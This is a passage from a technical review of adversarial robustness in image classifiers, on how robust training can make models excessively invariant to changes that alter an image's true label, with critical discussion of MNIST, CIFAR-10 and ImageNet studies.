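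Dimming the stroke of a 1 to 0.6 and brightening to 0.4 the black pixels that would complete a 4 produces an image that people see as a slightly uneven grey 4. The classifier's rounding turns this image back into exactly the original 1, so the network must give both images the same answer with the same confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues show several such pairs, including a 1 and a 4. The classifier is robust because it discards differences in brightness, but here only those differences separate the two digits.

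### When distance and true label disagree

Nobody would deploy the constant classifier, and few networks round their inputs. Ordinary robust training can lead to the same failure, however, because an l_p ball groups images by their distance from the original, which may have little to do with what they show. Tramèr and colleagues define when a distance would be suitable. A distance is aligned with the oracle O if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than every input with a different one:

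dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

If this fails for any choice of x, x₁ and x₂, the distance and the oracle are misaligned.

Even on very simple images, l_p distances don't reliably reflect whether the digit has changed. Suppose a 1 is drawn as a white vertical bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, an l_0 distance of 40 and an l_2 distance of about 6.3. Adding a horizontal bar at the top left, 8 pixels wide and 3 tall, turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only 24 pixels, an l_2 distance of about 4.9. In both l_0 and l_2, the 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is. In l_∞ both distances are 1, so that norm doesn't distinguish the two changes.

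The same happens with photographs. When Jacobsen and colleagues altered a picture of a tennis ball, a barely visible perturbation changed it by an l_2 distance of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry changed it by 23.2.

For an input x with true label y, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

The symbol ⊥ marks inputs with no sensible label. Changing 20 pixels of the 3 makes people read it as a 5, so the 3 has an ε* of at most 20 in l_0.

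Suppose the 24-pixel change that turns the bar-shaped 1 into a 7 is the smallest that produces another digit, so ε* is 24. A defender can harmlessly make a model constant in an l_0 ball of radius 23, because the ball contains no other digit. But the shifted 1, at a distance of 40, lies outside the ball, and the model may still misread it. A radius of 40 or more includes the shifted 1 but also the 7, which the model must then label "1". In general, wherever some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), a radius below ε*(x) can leave the model too sensitive, and a radius above it makes the model too invariant.

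The defender also has to choose one radius for a whole dataset, although ε* varies from image to image, so a radius that is too large for one image may be needlessly small for another. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined perturbed CIFAR-10 images at several l_∞ radii. At 8/255 the changes were imperceptible. At 16/255 some images looked unchanged and others had partly turned into another class. At 32/255 the changes often altered what the image seemed to show. Low-contrast images seemed to lose their label at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. This is plausible, since a faint outline takes less change to redraw, but it is based on looking at examples, not on measuring ε* for each image. On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

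When a ball contains images whose correct label has changed, adversarial training teaches the model wrong answers. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but training still uses the label "frog". When they doubled the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9% for a PGD-trained network and from 80.5% to 75.3% for a TRADES network. They blame the conflicting labels, which probably explain part of the loss. But larger perturbations also make training harder in other ways. Under a gradient-based attack of size 16/255, the TRADES network trained at 16/255 was less accurate than the one trained at 8/255 (10.1% against 19.3%), and wrong labels alone would not obviously cause that.

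### Could a better distance solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance to replace l_p distances is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

Finding an aligned distance for handwritten digits is equivalent to building a perfect digit classifier. Someone with an aligned distance could store an image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one. Alignment guarantees that a new 5 is closer to the stored 5 than to any other stored digit, and likewise for the other digits, so this nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier f could define an aligned distance by setting dist(x, x′) to 0 if f gives both inputs the same label and to 1 otherwise.

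The lemma implies that finding an aligned distance can't be a first step towards training a robust classifier, because the distance would already be a robust classifier. It is less relevant to distances that are imperfect but better than l_p. The definition of an aligned distance is demanding, since every 5, in any handwriting, has to be closer to a given 5 than any 6 is. A defender could make do with a ball around each image that includes the changes attackers are likely to make and excludes images of other classes.

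One such attempt is LPIPS, which measures how far apart two images are by comparing the internal values they produce in a neural network. It agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. Addepalli and colleagues tried using it to separate perturbed images that keep their label from those that do not. This worked when the network had adversarial training but failed when it had ordinary training. The lemma would lead us to expect this, because the distance was only as good as the network that computed it.

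### Ten unseen coordinates

With real images, people have to judge whether the correct label has changed. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed an artificial task in which the correct label can be calculated. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier computes the point's l_2 norm, its distance from the origin, and checks whether it exceeds 1.15.

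Jacobsen and colleagues studied a slightly defective version of this classifier, which computes the norm from only the first 490 of the 500 coordinates. They set its threshold at about 1.13, halfway between the largest value it gives for an inner training point and the smallest it gives for an outer one.

Despite this defect, the classifier is almost 100% accurate on test data. The squares of an inner point's coordinates add up to 1, so the ten unseen ones typically contribute 10/500, or 0.02. The unseen part then has a norm of √0.02 ≈ 0.14 and the seen part a norm of √0.98 ≈ 0.99. For a typical outer point, the seen part has a norm of about 1.29. Each seen norm is well on the correct side of the threshold.

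An attacker can leave the 490 seen coordinates of an inner point unchanged and enlarge the ten unseen ones until their norm is 0.84. The squared norm of the whole point is then 0.98 + 0.71 = 1.69, which is 1.3². The point is now on the outer sphere, so its true label has changed, but the classifier still classifies it as an inner point because the seen coordinates are the same.

Outer points have the opposite weakness. An attacker can shrink the seen part from 1.29 to just under 1.13 and enlarge the unseen part from 0.18 to about 0.64. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now calls it an inner point. This sensitivity-based attack cannot work on an inner point that stays on its sphere, because the seen part cannot exceed 1. The invariance-based attack cannot work on an outer point that the classifier gets right, because moving the point to the inner sphere would reduce its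 seen part from above 1.13 to 1 or less, and the classifier would correctly change its answer. A test that used only sensitivity-based attacks on inner points, moving them along their sphere, would therefore find no errors.

Training on balls did not cause this defect, so the example does not show that robust training creates excess invariance. The closest outer point to an inner point is 0.3 away, straight outwards, and the classifier labels it correctly. The point it mislabels is about 0.70 away, in directions it does not measure. The example shows that one missing piece of information can cause both kinds of error, and that a test for one kind may not reveal the other.

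### Why excessively invariant models still score well

A classifier can leave out part of its input and still make so few errors that no test set of realistic size would expose the problem. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 coordinates, a classifier that left out 62% of them would make only about one error in 10¹⁴ inputs. A network they trained with half the units it needed for a perfect solution had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

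A digit classifier can be constant in balls larger than ε* and still fit its training data if the balls around training images with different labels do not overlap. In MNIST, images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so their l_∞ distance is close to 1 and balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap. The dataset contains only tidy, centred digits and lacks the images in between, such as a 3 with just enough grey to make it a 5. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST would not include them.

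Such models also do well on new images, which is more surprising. One network has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST test images at an l_∞ radius of 0.4, so it must rely on something that predicts the label and survives changes that large. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly-robust feature, and they built an artificial task to show how one can arise. Each input in the task is a list of d + 2 numbers, and its class is either +1 or −1.

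- x₁ is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the true label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- x₃ to x_(d+2) each follow a bell curve with variance k, centred on 1/√d for the class +1 and on −1/√d for the class −1.

In the world at large, k is big. At k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove odd cases, which can make accidental patterns more regular. The model represents this clean-up by lowering k to 1 + α for the data on which researchers train and test. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time. (The original model also mislabels a small share of the examples, which the figures here leave out.)

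The model's first result is that a classifier is excessively sensitive if it gives weight to the features from x₃ onwards. Suppose d is 10,000. Each of these features is barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their sum is right 83% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.02 against the label makes that sign wrong 83% of the time, although the true label could only change if x₁ moved by more than 0.5. The classifier is vulnerable to perturbations of a size proportional to 1/√d, which shrinks as the number of features grows.

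Tramèr and colleagues state this result for the most accurate classifier possible. That seems too strong, because x₁ alone predicts the label as accurately as possible, and a classifier using only x₁ would resist every change below 0.5. The argument works if x₁ is hard to learn, a variant they mention.

The second result, on excess invariance, does not have this difficulty. An attacker can change the output of a classifier that returns the sign of x₂ only by moving x₂ by at least 1, so the classifier's accuracy stays at 95.5% under any l_∞ perturbation of up to 0.99. But moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, a change of 0.6, changes the true label from +1 to −1 without affecting the classifier's output. The table compares this classifier with the correct rule, which returns the sign of x₁.

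| | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Worst-case agreement with the true label, ε = 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.99, a rule that an attacker can always make wrong has higher robust accuracy than one that is never wrong. This happens because the formula for robust error assigns the original label to every point in the ball. Training to minimize this error at that radius therefore favors x₂.

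Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 may be a counterpart of x₂ in MNIST. In general, this count should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even under perturbations of 0.4. If such misleading features cause models to miss real changes, varying them at random in the training data should help. Researchers have tried this with partial success.

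Networks without robust training also rely on whatever predicts the label most easily. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on these images. When they removed the extra pixel at test time, the network misclassified 73.8% of the digits, although the digits were intact. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the error rate rose to 87.8% when the textures no longer matched the digits. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these errors to the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero once one feature predicts the labels, so training doesn't push the network to use the others.

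They also looked for the unused information inside the network. They built an invertible network, whose output has as many numbers as its input, so no information is lost. A few of the output numbers serve as logits, and the classifier does not use the rest. A second classifier trained on the unused numbers recognized the classes even better than the logits did. The network had therefore kept information about the digit that its answer did not depend on.

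### How far the argument reaches

When the radius is larger than ε*(x), robustness throughout the ball logically implies excess invariance. A model that classifies x correctly and gives the same answer everywhere in the ball must misclassify the nearest image with a different label, whatever its architecture or training method. This argument does not show whether the radii in common use are larger than ε*.

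Below ε*, nothing in the argument forces a model to be too invariant, since a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither kind of error. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied excess invariance in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers connected by citations. Researchers in this field usually let an attacker add or delete a few links. Many nodes have only a few links, so this can replace a node's entire neighbourhood and change the class it most plausibly belongs to. A model is "over-robust" if it keeps its answer when the most plausible class has changed.

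Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate the most likely class of each node instead of asking people. Every network they tested was over-robust, and much of what the usual measure counted as robustness was over-robustness. They also proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for a newly added node if robustness means keeping the answer only while the most likely class stays the same. The best possible classifier then achieves both.

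In a linear map, sensitivity and invariance can vary independently. Suppose a map multiplies an input u by 10 and an input v by 0.01. A change of 0.1 in u moves the output by 1, while a change of 10 in v moves it by 0.1. The numbers 10 and 0.01 are the map's largest and smallest singular values, the greatest and least factors by which it stretches any change. If the smallest were zero, some changes would have no effect. Replacing the 10 with 1 makes the map less sensitive to u, and replacing the 0.01 with 1 makes it more responsive to v. Neither replacement affects the response to the other input. Neural networks are not linear, so this example is only an analogy, but it rules out any general law that less of one error must mean more of the other. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the relation between the two kinds of robustness is unlikely to be simple in practice.

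Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training at small radii increases invariance. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with PGD at l_∞ radii of up to 0.4 and tested them on digits altered by 0.3 or 0.4, to which people had given new labels. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Excess invariance also extended beyond the training ball, even though robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 was more invariant than an undefended one to label-changing alterations of 0.3 and above, although its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. The test used a few dozen altered digits and one network architecture, so it shows that the effect can occur at small radii but not how common it is.

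Other findings suggest the opposite. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues found it hard to make a robust network produce nearly the same logits for two images of different classes, whereas ordinary networks commonly do so for very different images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* describes a search for images that differ strongly from an original but leave part of a network responding as before. On average, the images found for an l_∞-robust network were easier to interpret than those found for an ordinary one.

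Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the variety of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network gave the class a softmax value above 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. This was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust of their 18 networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Some of the images from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, while those from the ordinary network looked like noise.

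Part of this difference may come from the threshold. Robust networks typically give softmax values of only 60% to 70% to test images they classify correctly, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps only inputs with unusually high confidence. Even if the difference is real, it is compatible with excess invariance in a ball. Salvatore and colleagues looked for confidently classified images anywhere in the input space, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tested which class the network predicted close to a genuine image. A network may avoid classifying noise as a 3 and still classify an image of a 3 as a 3 after someone has changed the digit to a 5.

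## How often do robust models miss changes that people see?

On handwritten digits, the models with the highest robust accuracy in l_∞ balls missed almost every change within those balls that altered the correct label. This result comes from a few dozen images, and the comparison with ordinary models is less reliable than it first appears. For photographs, researchers have shown that quite small changes can alter what people see, but they have seldom checked whether robust models miss those changes.

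### Turning one digit into another

A test for excess invariance needs images that are close to an original but show something else, and only people can confirm that the label has changed. Because human labels are expensive, Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits without using any model, then tested every model on it.

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
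2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Such changes normally leave a digit recognizable.
3. Choose the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In their illustration it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and sort them into clusters.
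5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use an image generator trained on digits to score how plausible each result is as a 3.

The three clusters in the illustration give eight combinations, but one cluster alone is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

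The l_∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The program picks a target digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves each pixel towards the target by up to ε. At ε = 0.3, a white pixel that should become black drops only to 0.7, and a black pixel that should become white rises only to 0.3. The old strokes therefore stay brighter than the new ones, which helps explain why this attack often failed to change what people saw. A member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

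Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The altered digits gave these results:

| Alteration | Digits altered | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, automatic | 100 | 55% |
| l_∞ at 0.3, automatic | 100 | 21% |
| l_∞ at 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% |
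| l_∞ at 0.4, automatic | 100 | 37% |
| l_∞ at 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% |

A label was supposed to count as changed only if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new one, but some of these figures seem to follow a looser rule. For the l_0 attack, the paper reports 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 instead of 100. The 2019 workshop version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100. It also gives 14 changed labels for the l_∞ attack at 0.3, where the table has 21. The higher numbers probably include digits for which a new label got the most votes but less than 70%. Both versions used that looser rule to select the digits for testing models, so some of the "changed" digits were ambiguous even to people.

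### What the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended network and five robust models on the digits whose label had changed. Two of the robust models were trained with PGD, one for l_∞ balls of radius 0.3 and one for l_2 balls of radius 2. A third, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), learns to generate each digit and picks the one that best reproduces the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. The fifth, l_0 Sparse, uses a Fourier transform to remove changes confined to a few pixels.

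The next table shows each model's agreement with people on the 55 successful l_0 examples and its ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. An asterisk marks a test on a different kind of ball from the one the defence was designed for, so a poor result there does not mean the defence is broken.

| Model | Agrees with people's new label (55 digits) | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels changed |
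|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 43% |
| l_∞ PGD | 56%* | 0%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 63% |
| l_0 Sparse | 38% | 45% |
| l_2 PGD | 27%* | 40%* |

The undefended network agrees with people on altered digits more often than any other model in the table, although its robust accuracy is among the lowest. The three models that agree with people least often all have a robust accuracy of 40% or more. The test used only 55 digits, so each digit changes a model's agreement rate by almost 2 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. ABS and l_∞ PGD differ by only one digit out of the 55.

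The l_∞ results come from even fewer digits, 21 at a radius of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

| Model | Agrees with people, 0.3 (21 digits) | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.4 (37 digits) | Robust accuracy, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| l_0 Sparse | 19%* | 8%* | 27%* | 0%* |
| ABS | 14% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| l_2 PGD | 5%* | 1%* | 19%* | 0%* |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 77% | 8% | 60% |
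| l_∞ PGD | 0% | 92% | 16%* | 7%* |

At 0.3, the two models with high robust accuracy gave people's new label for none of the 21 digits. At 0.4, Binary-ABS was the only model with much robust accuracy left, and it agreed with people on only 3 of 37 digits. Each model's agreement with people was either higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 or stayed at the same very low level, though some of the differences are too small to mean much. Tramèr and colleagues explain that when two alterations both change the label, the smaller one is less likely to change a model's answer, so it makes the stronger invariance attack.

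Even the undefended network missed two-thirds of the changes at 0.3 and about half at 0.4. Robust training therefore can't be the only cause of these errors. Disagreement with people's new label also doesn't always mean excess invariance, because the model may have switched to a third digit instead of keeping the original one.

The workshop version gives the undefended model a much lower score on the l_0 examples, 54% instead of 80%. The five robust models have the same l_0 scores in both versions, so the difference comes from the undefended network. Compared with the 54% score, ABS and l_∞ PGD are no worse, and Binary-ABS gets about four fewer digits right. Only l_0 Sparse and l_2 PGD are clearly worse, and the l_0 examples lie outside the balls for which l_2 PGD was trained. On the l_∞ examples at 0.3, the workshop's undefended model scored 0%, so no robust model could do worse.

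The 2020 paper concludes that all the robust models do worse than an undefended one. That is true of the undefended network it used, a standard design called ResNet-18, but may not be true of undefended networks in general. The choice of undefended network does not affect the ranking of the robust models on the l_0 examples, or the finding that models with high l_∞ robust accuracy missed almost all the l_∞ changes.

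### Changing only the training radius

A fairer comparison keeps the network design fixed and varies only the training. The PGD experiments with training radii of up to 0.4, in which agreement with people fell as the radius grew, did this with the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used for MNIST. Ordinary robust accuracy rose over the same range:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
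|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.1 had no more robust accuracy at 0.3 than an undefended network, yet it missed more of the real changes of that size. Its training did protect it within smaller balls, which this table does not cover.

The same pattern appeared for changes to a few pixels. The team trained networks against l_1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of all the changes in brightness, as a stand-in for l_0. As the l_1 radius grew from 5 to 10 to 15, robust accuracy against changes to 25 pixels rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, while the networks' agreement with people on the l_0 examples fell.

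These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of six unrelated models, because a difference in architecture cannot explain the trend. They suggest that robust training itself increases excess invariance.

### A proof that guarantees wrong answers

A certified model shows the problem more clearly, because no one can attribute its mistakes to a weak attack or an unlucky training run. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) presents an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at an l_∞ radius of 0.4.

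Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automatic examples at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The network gave the original label for 96 of them and agreed with people on 63, though the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60%. People's labels had changed for 37 examples, but the network matched the new label on at most four of these, because it departed from the original label only four times.

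On the 50 handmade examples, the network agreed with people on six, or 12%. This is what one would expect if it kept the original label every time, because the human editor had failed to change the label of six examples. Random guessing among ten digits would give about the same agreement, but the network was probably not guessing.

The handmade digits also show how misleading a high robust accuracy can be. A classifier that always gave the same label as people would change its answer within a distance of 0.4 from at least 44 of those 50 digits. The usual formula would count each change as an error, so its robust accuracy on this sample could not exceed 12%. The certified network has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 87% on the full test set.

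At a radius of 0.3, the standard for MNIST, a person using an image editor changed the labels of 13 of 50 digits, so a model that agreed perfectly with people could reach at most 74% robust accuracy. The PGD-trained network scored 92%. The 74% limit is rough because it rests on 50 digits and one person's editing skill, but a more skilful person could only lower it, provided that people accepted the new labels.

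### Do the same errors occur with photographs?

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust in fairly large balls. They expect the same conflict to appear with photographs once models become robust enough. As evidence, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. These changes had l_2 sizes of 19 and 22, and random noise of the same size was barely visible. Such a replacement is possible in any photograph of a small object, because only the object's pixels need to change.

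A model that gave a constant answer throughout an l_2 ball of radius 22 would miss both replacements. But robust ImageNet models usually train at a much smaller radius, often 3. The pineapple is more than six times that distance from the original, so training does not require the model to ignore it. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a finding by Co and colleagues that an l_∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The usual l_∞ training radius is 4/255.

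On CIFAR-10, some models are trained at radii large enough to include changes that alter an image's label. Sharif and colleagues found that l_∞ changes of 25/255 could reliably fool human labellers, and Tsipras and colleagues used changes of 32/255 to turn images of one class gradually into another. At least two published defences aim for robustness at 32/255, and a model that achieved it would have to ignore such changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these defences may already be too invariant, but they did not test them on altered photographs.

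The best evidence at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 comes from a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues. They judged that 727 attacked images no longer clearly showed the object in their label. They counted an image as still valid if two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Each person was at least 21 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Removing the 727 images from the benchmark raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

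So some labels do change within 8/255, but the network did not miss those changes. In about 280 of the images, it switched to the same new answer as most of the people.

The study could not have found excess invariance, because it looked only at images for which the network had changed its answer. AutoAttack discards the others as failed attacks. To estimate how often the network misses real changes at 8/255, researchers would need to alter images in ways that change their correct labels, without using the network's mistakes to choose the alterations. Tramèr and colleagues made such alterations for digits.

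In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at detecting small adversarial perturbations but easily noticed those of 8/255. A person can notice that a picture of a frog has been altered and still see a frog, so these trials do not show how often perturbations change the label a person would give.

### Small changes that alter what people see

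Robust networks can help find changes that alter people's judgement. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals using ResNet-50 networks, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training at different l_2 radii. They ran PGD on a network to move each photograph either away from its correct class or towards a chosen one. People recruited online then saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

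The alterations had an l_2 size of up to 30, which is equivalent to changing each of an image's 150,528 values by about 20/255. The typical l_2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is much larger, at 130.

Changes generated using an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but with changes from a network trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had almost no effect. The results varied little when images were shown for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so short viewing times do not seem to explain them.

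So for many photographs, another category lies within an l_2 distance of 30. A model that gave the same answer throughout a ball of that radius would be wrong about many of the images inside it. The networks in this study were trained at much smaller radii, and their answers did change within the ball. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the altered images on separately trained networks of the same type. These robust networks were still more sensitive than people to this kind of alteration, and people typically needed changes about twice as large for their answers to shift as much.

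That result also tells us only a limited amount about excess invariance. The alterations came from a robust network's gradients, so they tend to involve features that similar networks respond to. Such a search would probably miss a change that people see and robust networks ignore.

### Searching for blind spots directly

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) searched for images that a network fails to distinguish from very different ones. The method starts with one photograph, such as a goose, and gradually changes it towards another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that would alter the network's confidence in "goose", and adds a small correction if that confidence begins to fall. The final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still labels it a goose with high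 confidence.

The method worked on both ordinary and robust networks, for about 1,000 starting photographs with five targets each. The robust networks were trained at an l_∞ radius of 4/255. For ResNet-50, the average difference between the final image and its target corresponds to an l_2 distance of about 3 for the ordinary network and 11 for the robust one. The image therefore had to differ more from the terrier before the robust network misclassified it as a goose.

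The type of error depends on the starting image. The final image looks like a case of excess invariance when compared with the goose, but it is a sensitivity-based example when compared with the terrier, and by that second comparison robust training helped.

Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless use another measurement to argue that adversarial training makes blind spots worse. They blended the original photograph with two of the final images in different proportions and recorded the network's confidence in the original class.

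| Network | Confidence on the original | Average confidence on the blends |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The robust ResNet-50 was almost as confident about the blends as about the original photographs, while the ordinary one was much less confident about the blends. But the other network, DeiT-S, was about four-fifths as confident about the blends as about the originals, with or without robust training.

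Balasubramanian and colleagues did not ask people to label the blends, and the correct label for a mixture of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat is unclear. If the goose remained the clearest object, high confidence in "goose" would be reasonable. The blends also extend far beyond the training ball, so the measurement does not show what happens inside it. It suggests that some robust networks respond very little to large changes, but it does not show how often they miss changes that people see.

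It is still unsettled whether training in small balls affects behaviour at large distances. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, which studies large alterations that leave a model's answer unchanged, describes the question as open in 2026.

### Evidence that robust models see more as people do

Research on the inside of networks is more favourable to robust training. A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, called features or representations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, so one can recover a fair likeness of an image from them. If two very different images had the same representation, it would be impossible to tell from it which one to recover.

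Feather and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with people. They made "model metamers", which are artificial images adjusted until one layer of a network responds to them as it does to a real image. If people recognize the same object in both images, the differences that don't affect that layer are roughly the kinds that people ignore.

According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from more than a dozen image networks into 16 categories. People could often recognize metamers from the early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise and were recognized little better than by guessing. Two networks that recognized spoken words gave similar results. Of the remedies the team tried, adversarial training improved recognition most, but the metamers were still harder to recognize than real images.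 *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that the improvement was large enough for Feather and colleagues to think the remaining mismatch could be avoided.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for images that differ as much as possible from the original at a chosen layer while still strongly activating the final unit for a class, such as "cup". Twenty-five people sorted these images into 12 categories. They recognized more of the images generated using a ResNet-50 with l_2 robust training than of those generated using an ordinary ResNet-50.

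The size of that advantage depended on the layer. For the robust network, people did best when the search had maximized the difference in pixels, and worse when it had maximized the difference in a deep layer. The order was reversed for the ordinary network, so the gap between the two networks was smaller for the deep layer. A network with l_∞ robust training did not show this decline, but other robust networks, rather than people, judged the images in that case.

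The improvement also seems to require a lot of robustness. Salvatore and colleagues generated images from noise, and none of those they show for a network with 43% robust accuracy was recognizable. Networks with robust accuracies of 60% and 71% produced recognizable animals, but only for a few classes.

### How can both findings be true?

A metamer test checks whether inputs that the network treats as equivalent also look equivalent to people. The MNIST study instead measures whether the network detects a change that people have confirmed. A network can therefore pass the metamer test and fail the MNIST one.

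Tests for metamers and tests for invariance-based adversarial examples also measure different outputs. Suppose a network gives an image of a 3 a logit of 9 for "3" and 1 for "5". After someone redraws the digit as a 5, the logits become 6 and 5. The network's internal response has changed a great deal, so the two images are not metamers. But "3" still has the highest logit, so the classification is the same and the new image is an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues note that their argument concerns the final classification and implies nothing about earlier layers.

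The radius probably matters as well. When the ball is small, robust training mostly teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so the network has to rely more on features that people can see. But if the ball contains other digits, the network must also ignore features that people need to tell digits apart. The ImageNet networks in the studies of internal features were trained at an l_2 radius of about 3, while the changes that altered people's judgments in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments were up to ten times as large. On MNIST, a ball of radius 0.4 around most digits contains another digit.

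If this explanation is right, a network's similarity to human perception should rise with the training radius and then fall. Gaziv and colleagues found a hint of this. Networks trained at a radius of 3 were better guides to what would change people's answers than networks trained at 1, and somewhat more efficient than those trained at 10. But three radii and one network design are too few to establish a general pattern.

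The MNIST experiments only partly fit the explanation, because agreement with people fell even at training radii below 0.1, where few if any balls should contain another digit. Perhaps an undefended network already relies on visible strokes on images as simple as MNIST digits, so robust training has less to correct. No one has tested this by repeating the MNIST study on photographs, with people confirming each change of label and the same network trained at several radii.

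## Can a steady answer around an input reveal an attack?

When an attacker pushes an image across the decision boundary, the altered image is still close to the original, but the model labels the two differently. If a model's answer is constant around clean images, any input with a differently labelled neighbour is therefore suspect. A constancy check searches for such a neighbour around each input the model receives and rejects the input if it finds one.

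### Doubling the protected radius

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved what such a check can achieve. His construction (Theorem 5) turns a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 into a detector for alterations of up to ε. The detector handles each input as follows.

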